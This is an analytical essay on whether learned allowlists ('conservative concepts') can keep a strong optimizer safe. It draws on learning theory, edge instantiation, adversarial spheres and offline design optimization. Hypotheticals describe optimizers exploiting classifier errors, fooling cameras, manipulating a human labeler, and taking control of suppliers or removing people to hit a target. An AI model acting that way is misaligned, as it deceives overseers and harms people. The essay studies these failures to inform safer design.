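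### Where the guarantee lapses

The number game shows how easily G can fail to be a box. On the number line, the smallest box around 3, 5, 13 and 19 contains everything from 3 to 19, including 4 and 14, which the player has already rejected. Adding a second feature, whether the number is odd, shrinks the box to the odd numbers from 3 to 19, which fits every label the player has given. But if the player was thinking of primes, this box still contains two false positives, 9 and 15, and an optimizer looking for the number with the most divisors would pick 15.

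People can safely keep a burrito for hours in a fridge or on a hot plate, but not at room temperature, so G has a gap at the temperatures in between. If the approved examples include both cold and hot burritos, the smallest box that contains them also covers lukewarm ones.

Feature values that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. Suppose a burrito should contain at most 5 grams of salt, which comes from the cheese and beans. People approve one burrito with 4 grams from the cheese and 1 from the beans, and another with 1 gram from the cheese and 4 from the beans. The smallest box containing both examples also includes a burrito with 4 grams from each, or 8 in total. Designers could prevent this by adding total salt as a feature, but only if they foresaw the problem.

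A missing feature is a worse problem. If no feature measures botulinum toxin, a poisoned burrito can have the same values as a wholesome one, in which case A contains either both or neither. More examples don't fix this, but adding the feature does, even if none of the examples is poisoned. The approved burritos contain practically no toxin, so the upper limit is practically zero. The designers don't need to know that the substance is dangerous as long as the system measures it.

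This is an advantage over a blocklist, and it gives designers a reason to measure as much as they can. But they still have to list every respect in which a burrito can go wrong. That list is shorter than a list of all bad burritos, and they might manage to write it. For plans that affect people's lives, the equivalent list looks a lot like the one they can't write, according to premise 1.

The guarantee also depends on every approval being correct. If someone approves a single burrito with a dangerous dose of toxin because it looked fine, the upper limit rises to that dose, and the 33,000 good examples don't lower it.

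### Applicants who change in order to be accepted

Several theorems from 2025 extend the smallest-box result to other kinds of rule, for classifiers whose subjects react to them. This somewhat resembles an optimizer searching an allowlist. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that publishes a credit-score cutoff, after which applicants just below it pay off debts until they pass. In the formal version, each applicant is a point that can move to any point in a certain set. A rejected applicant moves to an accepted point if one is within reach, and if there are several, the analysis assumes the worst case. The classifier errs if it accepts someone who is unqualified after moving, or if it rejects a qualified person who can't reach an accepted point.

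Being strict does little harm in this setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with a score of 600 or more are good customers and that anyone can gain 20 points with some effort. If the bank has too little data to locate the true cutoff and publishes 615, every good customer either passes already or can get there, and everyone who passes is a good customer. The bank makes no errors, even though 615 is not the true cutoff.

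A false positive, however, can cause many errors. In another example, applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the qualified ones are those between 1/4 and 3/4, except for a single point b at a random place in that range. Applicants inside the range can't move, and those outside it can move anywhere. In ordinary machine learning, b would be harmless, because the chance that an applicant is exactly at b is zero. But if the classifier accepts b here, the half of applicants who are outside the range may all move there. No finite sample is enough to locate b, and a classifier that accepts very little to avoid it rejects too many qualified applicants. Attias and colleagues show that any learning method has an expected error of at least 25%.

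They prove that learning does succeed for every class of rules that is closed under intersection and not too flexible. A class is closed under intersection if the overlap of any two of its rules is also a rule in the class. Boxes have this property, since the overlap of two boxes is a box, but pairs of intervals, as in the example with b, do not. The learner picks the smallest rule in the class that covers all the approved examples. If the true concept belongs to the class, this rule has no false positives, so it works whatever the applicants can turn into. The class's VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, must be finite, and the number of examples that suffices grows in proportion to it.

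A partial converse also holds. Suppose there are finitely many possible cases, at least one of them is rejected by every rule in the class, and the class is not closed under intersection on the remaining cases. Then, for some population and some pattern of possible moves, no learner that has to pick a rule from the class can succeed. A learner that may use other rules can sometimes succeed. For example, suppose the class consists of half-spaces, which accept everything on one side of a flat boundary through the centre of a sphere, and the applicants are spread evenly over the sphere and can all move by some fixed angle. Attias and colleagues get zero error with high probability by accepting only the points that every half-space consistent with the examples accepts.

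Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, give an exact condition for learning without false positives, which they credit to Natarajan. The class of rules must have a finite VC dimension, and whatever labels the learner has seen, there must be a single narrowest rule among those that fit them, meaning one that accepts only cases all the others accept too. They prove that nearly the same condition decides whether learning always succeeds with applicants who change. The only difference is that no narrowest rule is needed when the sample contains no refusals, because then almost everyone is probably qualified already and few people have a reason to change.

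They also show that even the exact list, a classifier that accepts only perfect copies of the approved examples, does well if almost every qualified applicant can turn into one of them. This requires a dense set of examples. If applicants are spread evenly in a space of 100 features, halving the distance they can move multiplies the bound on the number of examples by about 2¹⁰⁰. A system that makes screwdrivers can't use such a list, because it can't make perfect copies.

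The applicants resemble an optimizer only if they really change, not if they pretend to. When everyone can imitate everyone else, accepting a single point lets in all the unqualified applicants, and Sharma and Sun show that no learning method can then keep the error low, except in trivial cases. An AI system asked for a sandwich could pretend in this way by holding a photograph of one in front of the camera. So the theorems support an allowlist only if it is defined by the objects themselves rather than by how they look to the camera.

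They also assume that the true concept belongs to the class, just as the smallest-box guarantee assumes that G is a box. The 2025 work further assumes that what each applicant can turn into doesn't depend on the classifier. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops this assumption, but it matters less, because if a classifier has no false positives, no applicant can become one, however the classifier affects their options.

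Attias and colleagues also tested weighted losses of the kind proposed on Arbital, using three real datasets and a synthetic one where they could not rely on such a rule. The cautious classifiers sometimes began with more errors, but their errors fell quickly, in some cases to zero, once rejected applicants could improve. A heavier penalty on false positives usually increased the gain. These results are encouraging for the weighted loss, but applicants who make limited improvements are a much milder test than an optimizer that searches for mistakes.

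### Leaving caution to the learner

In a comment on Arbital, Christiano (2016) doubted that designers need to work on conservative concepts. He suggested that the system keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like one. An extreme object would presumably get a low probability, because many of the plausible meanings would exclude it.

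Yudkowsky replied that this might not be the same as learning a narrow concept. If the approved burritos are fresh and the refused ones stale, the system might raise the probability by removing every trace of staleness, making a burrito fresher than any normal one. Or it might learn how people classify burritos and then present a weird object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain that it is one. He granted that a system with enough hypotheses might avoid this by itself, for instance by considering that something too fresh might not count as a burrito. But he thought that building in conservatism directly might be easier for systems not far beyond human ability.

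Three days later, Christiano distinguished two cases. In the first, the designers hope the AI will generalize "burrito" from the examples to new objects as they intend. He felt hopeless about this. In the second, a burrito is whatever a certain process would identify as one, given enough time, and people can run that process. The designers then only have to worry about the AI making mistakes. A system that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can get a high reward by making only definite burritos, so ordinary training already favours caution. On this view, designers might study conservative concepts to understand what the learner is doing, but they don't have to build them in.

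Yudkowsky thought case 1, generalizing narrowly from sample burritos, was much easier than defining an ideal test for burritos, which would probably have to cover all the poisons that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether case 2 assumes a rating machine that the AI can't tamper with and that no unknown poison can fool.

Christiano answered that it depends on how powerful the judge has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but thought the judge probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. A judge that checks 1% of the burritos can use 50 times the maker's resources on each check and still increase total resource use by only half. It can also evaluate the steps of a plan before the maker takes them, and look at the maker's computations. The maker might still think of a trick that the judge doesn't,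 and Christiano considered this the biggest open problem for his approach.

Christiano's proposal needs a judge that detects the poison. His argument that training favours caution is convincing for mistakes that occur during training and that the judge notices. It is much less convincing for the case that worried Yudkowsky, a poison that nobody involved knows about. A narrow concept could still exclude that poison if the system measures something that the poison changes.

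Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to work on first. In the comments on *Open subproblems*, Christiano wanted to set up everything as a learning problem and then see which parts learning handles badly, since hand-coded solutions have a poor record in AI. Yudkowsky worried that tests might not settle the question until it was too late. A simple system might seem to learn a concept perfectly only because the test problems were like the training problems. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

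### Whether there is one narrow concept to find

These theorems define the narrowest rule exactly, but only relative to a class of rules and a set of features that someone has already chosen. They therefore do not settle Taylor and colleagues' doubt about whether conservative concepts are a natural kind. In the number game, the narrowest range of whole numbers contains seventeen numbers, the narrowest range of odd numbers contains nine, and the narrowest range of primes contains seven. Each is the right answer for its own class, and the theorems give no basis for choosing between the classes.

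The system might find the features itself. Taylor and colleagues suggest compressing the examples to their most important features, then making new objects that resemble the examples only in those features. But the compressing network may treat a bizarre object as a perfect match, so this could move the problem into that network. If there is no general principle for choosing features, designers will have to choose them again for each new task, and a mistake may not show up in any of the approved examples.

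## Why a search is drawn to the edge of what is permitted

Even a narrow concept covers many different objects, and an optimizer picks the highest-scoring one, which is rarely ordinary. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes this tendency for the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme, unnatural instance of what people asked for. An allowlist limits how extreme the instance can be, but a strong search will usually go right up to that limit.

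In a made-up example, a system has 10 kilograms of steel and is scored on the number of screwdrivers it makes. It can make 100 that weigh 100 grams each. But Taylor and colleagues warn that the simplest concept of a screwdriver may include extremely tiny ones, in which case the system can make 10,000 that weigh 1 gram each. If it has instead learned a narrow concept from approved screwdrivers that weigh 50 to 200 grams, it makes 200 that weigh 50 grams each. This is a big improvement because people can use them, but every one is as light as the lightest approved screwdriver.

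The system tends towards tiny screwdrivers because the score pushes it that way every time. The word "screwdriver" is vague enough to allow them, but a system that picked at random from everything the word covers might make one only now and then.

### Variables missing from the score

The score in this example doesn't depend on size. Computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimizing it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

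The word "often" is needed because the search does not push a variable to an extreme if it has no connection to the score. If all paints cost the same, the system gains nothing by choosing an extreme colour for the handles. It does gain by making each screwdriver smaller, because that leaves more steel for the next one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of Russell's observation for attributes that compete for shared resources. People value all the attributes, but the system's objective includes only some of them. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute, such as shaft thickness, were still above its minimum. The system could raise its score by making the shafts slightly thinner and using the saved steel to make more screwdrivers,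 so the state wasn't final.

When a system ignores something valuable and drives it to its minimum, the harm depends on how low that minimum is, as Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In one example, a world's value is its happiness x plus its beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximizes only happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. A world that started with 3 of each would lose value, while one that started with 2 of each would gain slightly.

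An allowlist can raise the minimum. If it excluded any world with less than 3 units of beauty, the same system would stop at 3.59 units of happiness and 3 of beauty, for a total of 6.59. That is within 1% of the best possible total, even though beauty is at the edge of what the rule allows and is still not part of the score. But the system has to measure beauty well enough to enforce the minimum, and the designers may have left beauty out of the score because it is hard to measure.

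### Why the maximum lies on the boundary

The pull towards the edge also affects variables that the score does include. If the score has no local maximum inside the permitted region, A, then its maximum over A lies on A's boundary. (A local maximum is a plan that scores at least as high as every plan close to it.)

To see why, suppose that the highest-scoring plan in A is not on the boundary. Then every plan close enough to it is also in A, and none of those plans scores higher. The plan is therefore a local maximum inside A, which the assumption rules out. The argument requires A to contain a highest-scoring plan, which is true if the score varies continuously and A is bounded and includes its own edge.

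Many scores satisfy the assumption. A score does so if it always rises with one particular feature, because the system can then improve any plan inside A by increasing that feature a little.

The proof guarantees only that the best plan is somewhere on the boundary, which may mean that a single feature is at its limit. A linear score can push every feature to its limit. Suppose a plan has 100 features, the rule permits each to take any value from 0 to 1, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The best plan sets each feature with a positive weight to 1 and each feature with a negative weight to 0. If no weight is exactly zero, all 100 features end up at an extreme, even those with weights as small as 0.001.

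A plan drawn uniformly at random from A will also almost certainly have some features near their limits. Each feature has an 80% chance of falling in the middle 80% of its range, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. On average, 20 features fall in the outer parts of their ranges. Lecture slides from UMass sum up this property of high-dimensional shapes as "All points are outliers". The optimizer's plan is unusual because all of its features are at their limits. The chance that a random plan has all 100 features even in the outer 20% of their ranges is about 1 in 10⁷⁰.

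*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, connects Russell's observation to the fundamental theorem of linear programming, which covers linear scores on regions with flat sides. It adds that something similar tends to hold in practice for other problems. That seems plausible for scores that keep rising, but other scores can peak well inside A.

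### When the edge is dangerous

If A lies inside the acceptable set, G, the edge of A is as safe as the centre, so the pull towards the edge does no harm.

An allowlist can prevent a catastrophe even when a system's score is wrong, as a railway example from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Two trains approach a junction, and a system sets each of two switches to "straight" or "turn". People value the four combinations at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash that happens if both trains turn. The system's score matches theirs on the first three but gives the crash 1.0, so the system crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that a single wrongly valued state is enough to make such a catastrophic score possible, provided that people regard no state as perfect and do not value all states equally. But if an allowlist contained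 only the three combinations without a crash, the system would choose the best of them using the same faulty score. The allowlist would work even though every plan is at an extreme, since a switch has no moderate setting.

The objection applies when premise 3 is slightly false, and it matters most when A is wrong near its edge, where one would expect the mistakes to be. Taylor and colleagues note that training data often represent edge cases poorly. The smallest box around the approved examples also contains combinations that nobody approved, as with the salt from cheese and beans, and a search for the best score tends to pick the most extreme of them. A system that saves money on both shafts and steel would combine the thinnest approved shaft with the softest approved steel, even if they came from different screwdrivers and the result may snap. With 100 features, the highest-scoring plan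 could combine the extremes of 100 different examples.

Suppose that people would accept the plan with 100 features only if its features add up to at most 60, but the learned rule checks only that each one is between 0 and 1. The features of a random permitted plan add up to about 50, and only about 1 plan in 4,000 exceeds 60. Testers who checked 1,000 random plans would probably find nothing wrong. But a search that maximizes a score with a positive weight on every feature selects the plan with a total of 100, which is the worst violation the rule permits.

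The danger also depends on which feature values the score rewards. If it rewarded high values of 50 features and low values of the other 50, the best plan would still have every feature at its limit, but its total would be exactly 50 and people would accept it. So the edge is dangerous when the qualities that raise the score also cause the harm. In the happiness story, a drug's strong effect on the brain does both.

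### Aiming for the middle

Designers could try to avoid the edge by making the score highest at an ordinary value. For example, a system might aim to make screwdrivers that weigh exactly 100 grams, or to make exactly 15 widgets.

The post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* grants that Russell's observation is less obvious for such targets, but argues that they can be dangerous as well. Let v be the number of widgets and let the score be −(v − 15)². Chance events affect production, so the system maximizes the expected score, which is

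−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²

The second term reaches its best value, zero, when the system produces 15 widgets on average, which an ordinary factory can do. The first term, the variance, measures how much the number fluctuates, and the system can keep reducing it by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers, and removing people who might get in the way. In a similar example from Arbital, a system scores 1 for filling a cauldron and 0 for failing. The system can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building more agents that keep refilling the cauldron.

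In both cases the plan is extreme even though the product is ordinary, so a conservative concept of a widget doesn't help. Conservative planning might help if it limits things like spare capacity and control over suppliers, but the search then pushes against those limits.

### Safety margins

Another reply is to distrust the outer part of A and remove it. Trimming 5% from each end of every feature's range leaves values between 0.05 and 0.95. With 100 features, only about 0.003% of the volume remains, the same share as for any rule that accepts 90% of each range. The University of Houston's *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* explains that shrinking any shape by a factor of 1 − ε in d dimensions leaves (1 − ε)ᵈ of its volume.

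With equal weights, this change lowers the optimizer's score by only 5%, although it sounds drastic. The optimizer moves to the corner of the smaller region, where every feature is at 0.95 and the total is 95, still far above the limit of 60. To make that corner acceptable, designers would have to lower every feature's upper limit to 0.6. The rule would then refuse plans that people would happily accept, such as one with a single feature at 0.7 and the others at 0.1.

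A margin works if the designers know roughly how wrong the boundary can be. If the only mistake is that each true limit may be up to 5% of the range inside the learned one, the shrunken A lies inside G, which restores the guarantee. Engineers often know the size of the error because they can estimate how much loads or materials vary. An example in *A Novel Reliability-based Robust Design Multi-objective Optimization Formulation Applied in Chemical Engineering* (2020) requires the design to satisfy each constraint with a probability of about 99.86%. A stricter target moves the best design further from the one that ignores uncertainty and makes it more costly.

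Fixed margins work less well even in engineering. According to *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021), safety factors usually make designs too conservative, but badly chosen ones can still leave a design unreliable because they don't account for how the uncertainty is distributed. *Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026), on a pair of satellites, reports that margins made the design unnecessarily worse without guaranteeing in advance that it would be reliable enough. The alternative, estimating the probability of failure directly, made each optimization step take roughly 100 times as long. The designers of an allowlist may not have that option, since they would need to know how likely the learned concept is to be wrong, and in which direction.

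### Preferring typical instances

Arbital's article on conservative concepts suggests that a system might avoid edge instantiation if it tried to "stay in the center" of what people have approved. Designers could add a bonus to the score for typical plans, and the highest-scoring plan may then no longer lie on the boundary. But they need a definition of "typical", and the obvious ones go wrong when there are many features.

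The simplest definition is being close to average in every respect. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels tested this definition on 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel, using ten body measurements that matter for clothing. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if the man's value was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean (roughly the middle 30%). Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height, 302 of those also had an average chest, and none were average on all ten measurements. A rule that accepted only men who were average on all ten would have rejected every man in the study, although all were real examples. Something average can also be unsafe, like the lukewarm burrito.

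Another definition uses a probability model and treats the object with the highest probability density as the most typical. This fails for a similar reason. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes a simple model of images whose densest point is a plain grey image, but images drawn from the model never look like that. The density is highest at the centre, but the region near the centre has so little volume that practically all the draws fall in a thin shell around it.

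This suggests a third definition, the "typical set", which contains the points whose log-density is close to the average. Suppose that the 100 features are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nearly all draws then lie at a distance of about 10 from the centre, and the test accepts any point at that distance. An optimizer maximizing the total can set every feature to 1. Each value is ordinary and the distance is exactly 10, so the plan passes. But totals of random draws have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so the plan's total of 100 is ten standard deviations above the mean, and the test doesn't check the total.

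Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, identify a deeper problem that remains even with a perfect model. Density depends on how one describes the objects. Under weak assumptions, one can redescribe them, without losing information, so that they are spread evenly over a cube. The density is then the same everywhere, and neither of the last two definitions can single out an odd object. In the earlier example, the 100 features between 0 and 1 already form a cube. If ordinary plans are spread evenly over it, the corner that the optimizer picks has the same density as the centre.

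Le Lan and Dinh conclude that people who want to detect anomalies have to state their prior knowledge explicitly. For an allowlist, this means choosing the respects in which a plan should be typical. A system could instead draw a plan at random from ordinary ones. That plan would usually be typical under any description, but drawing at random weakens the search, as a quantilizer does.

### Refusing whatever is exceptional

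The first-order test is whether a plan resembles approved ones. Yudkowsky suggests a second-order rule that would refuse a plan that passes this test if no other passing plan has some special property the search is looking for. In the example with the limit of 60, the plan with a total of 100 passes the first-order test, but the second-order rule refuses it because no other permitted plan has such a high total.

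Yudkowsky notes that this may cause "weird reflective problems", because any event the AI plans is special in that the AI planned it. If a system's model of the world includes the system itself, the burrito it is about to make is the only one it chose. The score causes the same problem. Unless there is a tie, the best permitted plan is the only one that scores so highly, so the rule excludes it. The next plan then becomes the best and is excluded too, and if this continues, the system can't do anything.

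An obvious fix is to ignore properties that refer to the system or its score. The designers would also have to say which of the remaining properties matter, since some are trivial. For example, a burrito may be the only one that weighs exactly 212.437 grams. "Only" is also too strict, because if the rule refuses a burrito with 8 grams of salt on the grounds that no other permitted one has as much, the system can make one with 7.99 grams.

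It would make more sense to refuse properties that are rare among ordinary permitted plans. This requires a base distribution, to define which plans are ordinary, and a threshold for rarity. The search then goes to that threshold. Suppose ordinary plans are spread evenly over the cube and the rule refuses any total that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them reach. The highest total the system can get is about 59, which people would accept. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, the system can reach nearly 61, which people would not accept.

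## Inputs that the classifier wrongly accepts

An optimizer may also find something that the classifier wrongly accepts as a screwdriver, such as a photograph of a screwdriver held up to the camera. This differs from the pull towards the edge of the permitted region, A, because a screwdriver at the lightest approved weight is still a screwdriver. The classifier may accept the photograph with complete confidence. The photograph then lies deep inside A, so trimming A's outer part does not remove it. If a search found the photograph, it is an adversarial example.

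### Rare errors and large searches

Testers usually judge a classifier by its error rate on ordinary cases. Suppose that only one in a million ordinary candidates is a false positive. A search that examines N independent candidates finds at least one false positive with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N. This is about 63% for a million candidates and 99.3% for five million.

A search that encounters a false positive won't necessarily choose it. If candidates' scores were unrelated to the classifier's errors, the top-scoring candidate would be a false positive only one time in a million, however many candidates the search examined. If every false positive outscored every acceptable candidate, the probability would be 63%, the same as the chance of encountering a false positive at all. Most cases are presumably somewhere in between, but there is reason to expect a connection. Something the classifier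 mistakes for a sandwich can lack most of what makes a sandwich expensive, so a system that tries to save money will tend to prefer it.

Random testing can't easily rule out false positives. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below one in a million, testers need to check about 3 million random candidates without finding a false positive. For a search over N candidates to have at most a 1% chance of meeting one, the rate must be below about 1 in 100N. To confirm that with the same confidence, people would have to check about 300N candidates without an error. This also assumes that the system draws its candidates at random, but a good search moves towards whatever scores well.

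### The block that was not in the slot

The robot that held a block where the cameras showed it inside its slot is a small physical example of this. The block was far from the slot, so it was not a borderline case.

The evidence for this story is thin. It is a second-hand account in an Arbital comment, which is unsigned on the archived page. The commenter was not certain that Chelsea Finn's group had fixed the problem by adding joint positions, and warned that the case does not illustrate the full difficulty.

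Adding joint positions still makes sense because the robot then has to pass a second test that doesn't depend on the viewing angle. If the gripper holds the block firmly and the joints are where they would be for a block in the slot, then the block is in the slot. The remaining false positives pass both tests, for example when the block slips in the gripper. An extra sensor is therefore most useful if it detects a physical condition of success that the system cannot easily fake.

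The person who provides the labels can also be the weak sensor. In another example from Arbital, one user holds strawberries and other objects up to a camera, and a second user presses a button for each strawberry. The concepts "strawberry" and "whatever makes the second user press the button" fit the training data equally well, but a system that learned the latter might manipulate the second user. Arbital suggests forcing the concept to relate the object to the button without passing through the second user, but leaves open how to do so.

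### Errors too rare for testing to find

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied rare errors using synthetic data. They trained neural networks to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3, and each point has 500 coordinates. A point's class depends only on its distance from the centre, so a single threshold, such as 1.15, would classify every point correctly.

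Their main network trained on 50 million points and then classified 20 million new random points without an error. The researchers then searched for errors by starting from random points and moving each one along its sphere in small steps, in whatever direction made the network do worse. On the inner sphere, the nearest error the search found was on average only 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The network also confidently assigned some points more than 2 units from the centre to the sphere of radius 1.

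A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfect on random points and still be badly wrong. After a suitable rotation, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, and on the outer sphere to 1.69. The network is therefore perfect if and only if every α lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1.

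Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the αs are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point spreads its length over all the axes, which averages the αs to about 0.8. The sum is close to 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, so the network classifies both correctly. It would misclassify fewer than 1 random point in 10³⁰. But a search can find an outer point whose whole length lies on one axis with an α of 0.5. The sum is then 1.69 × 0.5, or about 0.85, and the network accepts the point as belonging to the inner sphere.

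When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 αs were outside the correct range, although 20 million random tests found no errors and the estimated error rate was at most about 10⁻¹¹. With unlimited data, the network became perfect. But when they started another run from a perfect network, further training made it imperfect within 1,000 steps. Training can reduce the average loss while making the worst case worse.

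In 2,000 dimensions, even a version of this rule that ignores 62% of its input numbers has an estimated error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. Testers of an allowlist might therefore find no errors in a rule that lets an optimizer freely change more than half of an object's features.

### How far the spheres generalize

Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every classifier on this task. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

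Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at most about 0.10 away. Lowering the rate to one in a million only increases this to about 0.21. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors form a single cap around one pole, a cap with 1% of the surface extends nearly to the equator, where most points are.

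The result for spheres probably doesn't hold for all data, which leaves more hope for allowlists. Gilmer and colleagues tried the same comparison on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary network mislabelled 0.7% of the digits, and its nearest errors were 1.3 away on average. They also constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and was 6.59 away. So on real images, a classifier could in principle keep its errors much further away without making fewer of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, concludes that high-dimensional geometry is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

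Even on the spheres, the errors come from the learner rather than the task. Because the spheres are high-dimensional, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses these distances to build features that give a nearly perfect classifier from a modest number of examples, even when an adversary picks the points. The post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats the spheres as some evidence that the usual way of training networks, by many small corrections, partly causes adversarial examples. It contrasts this with the view that the training is fine and the data never implied the behaviour people wanted.

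An allowlist's designers need to know whether the classifier wrongly accepts an input because training failed to find the concept or because the examples don't determine it. A better learner solves the first problem, but in the second case, as when nothing measures a burrito's toxin, it has no more information to use.

### Search against a learned score

Researchers in the sphere experiments looked for errors deliberately, but people doing engineering design often run into them by accident. Testing each candidate protein, robot body or aircraft part is slow or dangerous, so they train a model on past designs to predict performance, then search for the design with the best prediction. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar et al., 2021) reports that this search easily finds designs that the model rates highly only because its predictions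 for them are wrong.

Here error and score are connected, because overestimating a design raises its score. Suppose a million designs are equally good, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The design with the highest prediction then has an error of about +4.9. If the designs' true quality also varies, with the same standard deviation, the highest prediction is about 6.9 above average, and half of that is error. The search has still found a design that is 3.4 above average, which is disappointing but useful.

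Errors do more harm when they are largest for the worst designs. According to Trabucco and colleagues, this can happen when the valid designs form a thin region in a space with many dimensions. Nearly every direction leads out of that region to designs that were not in the model's training data. The model rates some of these far too highly, though they may not be valid. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) treats the result as a form of reward hacking.

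*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) argues that unfamiliar designs are only part of the problem. Training rewards a model for accurate predictions on average, but the search depends on it ranking the very best designs correctly. The sphere experiments showed the same gap, since a tiny average error was a poor guide to the worst case.

An obvious remedy is to keep the search near the data, but a search that stays extremely close to known designs may miss the best ones. *Design-Bench* (2022), a set of test problems for these methods, points out that the best designs lie in the tail of the data in almost all practical cases.

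### Marking down unfamiliar designs

Trabucco and colleagues change the score so that the search has less reason to leave familiar ground. Their method repeats these steps during training:

1. Take a known design and move it uphill on the model's current predictions for 50 steps. It ends up at the sort of design that a search would find.
2. Adjust the model to lower its prediction there.
3. Adjust the model to raise its predictions for the known designs, so that it does not become pessimistic about everything.
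4. Keep fitting the measured performance of the known designs.

If the markdown is too weak, the search still finds overrated designs, but if it is too strong, the search stays among the known designs. The researchers therefore limited how far the average prediction for the designs from step 1 could exceed the average prediction for the known ones. One value of the limit worked for all their continuous problems and another for all the discrete ones.

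The method performed best on four of seven test problems, which included protein sequences, robot bodies and superconducting materials. Overall it did 1.16 times as well as the best earlier method, and 1.3 times as well in a setting with many dimensions. These gains are in the quality of the designs the search found, and they don't show whether anything could still fool the model.

The protection also depends on how far the optimizer searches. The final search starts from the best known design and takes 50 steps, the same number as in training, so that it stays where training has already reduced the model's overestimates. The results were fairly stable when the researchers varied the number of steps. But the theoretical guarantee that the model doesn't overestimate covers only designs near the data and requires several assumptions. An optimizer that searches much further can reach designs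 where training hasn't corrected the model.

A large enough predicted benefit can outweigh the markdown, as it can outweigh the penalty on unknown objects in Armstrong's grid world. Overestimating an option's value produces such a large predicted benefit.

### Training on the mistakes

Adversarial training applies the same cycle of patching to the classifier rather than to the plans. Developers search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, add them to the training data with the right labels, and repeat. Each round removes the false positives that developers found, and the method works to the extent that the classifier generalizes from them to the ones developers missed.

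Adversarial training generalizes to some extent. Gilmer and colleagues cite results on handwritten digits in which it made a classifier more robust without lowering its ordinary error rate. They also cite an attack that found errors just beyond the distance covered in training. For the spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* reports that adversarial training of standard networks becomes extremely difficult in high dimensions.

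Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compared two forms of adversarial training with three other defences on a dataset of 569 breast tumours, 212 of them malignant. The classifiers used three features measured from images of cell nuclei. The researchers converted these features to ranks, and an adversary could then shift them by up to 8% of their range. Over 100 random splits of the data and 17 attack strengths, including no attack, the two adversarially trained networks misclassified 6.8% and 7.0% of cases. The researchers' own method, which tests under attack to choose how much to smooth the data, misclassified 6.4%, and two methods based on the nearest examples misclassified 8.9% and 9.6%. The comparison did not include an undefended classifier, so it doesn't show how much any of the defences reduced errors.

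Adversarial training also needs someone who can label the new inputs correctly. A tester can tell a photograph of a sandwich from a real one, but would label an unknown poison as safe, and that error would go into the training data. The dispute over Christiano's judge raises the same issue. Christiano notes in the comments on Arbital that if the judge's estimates were never predictably worse than the system's own, picking the option the judge rates highest would be the same as picking the option that the system's own estimates rank highest, so there would be nothing to exploit. A judge that can miss even one trick does not meet this condition.

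### Refusing whatever is far from the data

The simplest form of default-deny is to have the classifier refuse anything strange, instead of correcting its mistakes on strange objects. Many early proposals tried to detect adversarial examples by their unusual statistics, and Gilmer and colleagues note that many such defences failed. These defences had little chance of working on the spheres, because the errors found by search are the same kind as any other errors. Most of a reasonably accurate classifier's errors lie close to points it classifies correctly.

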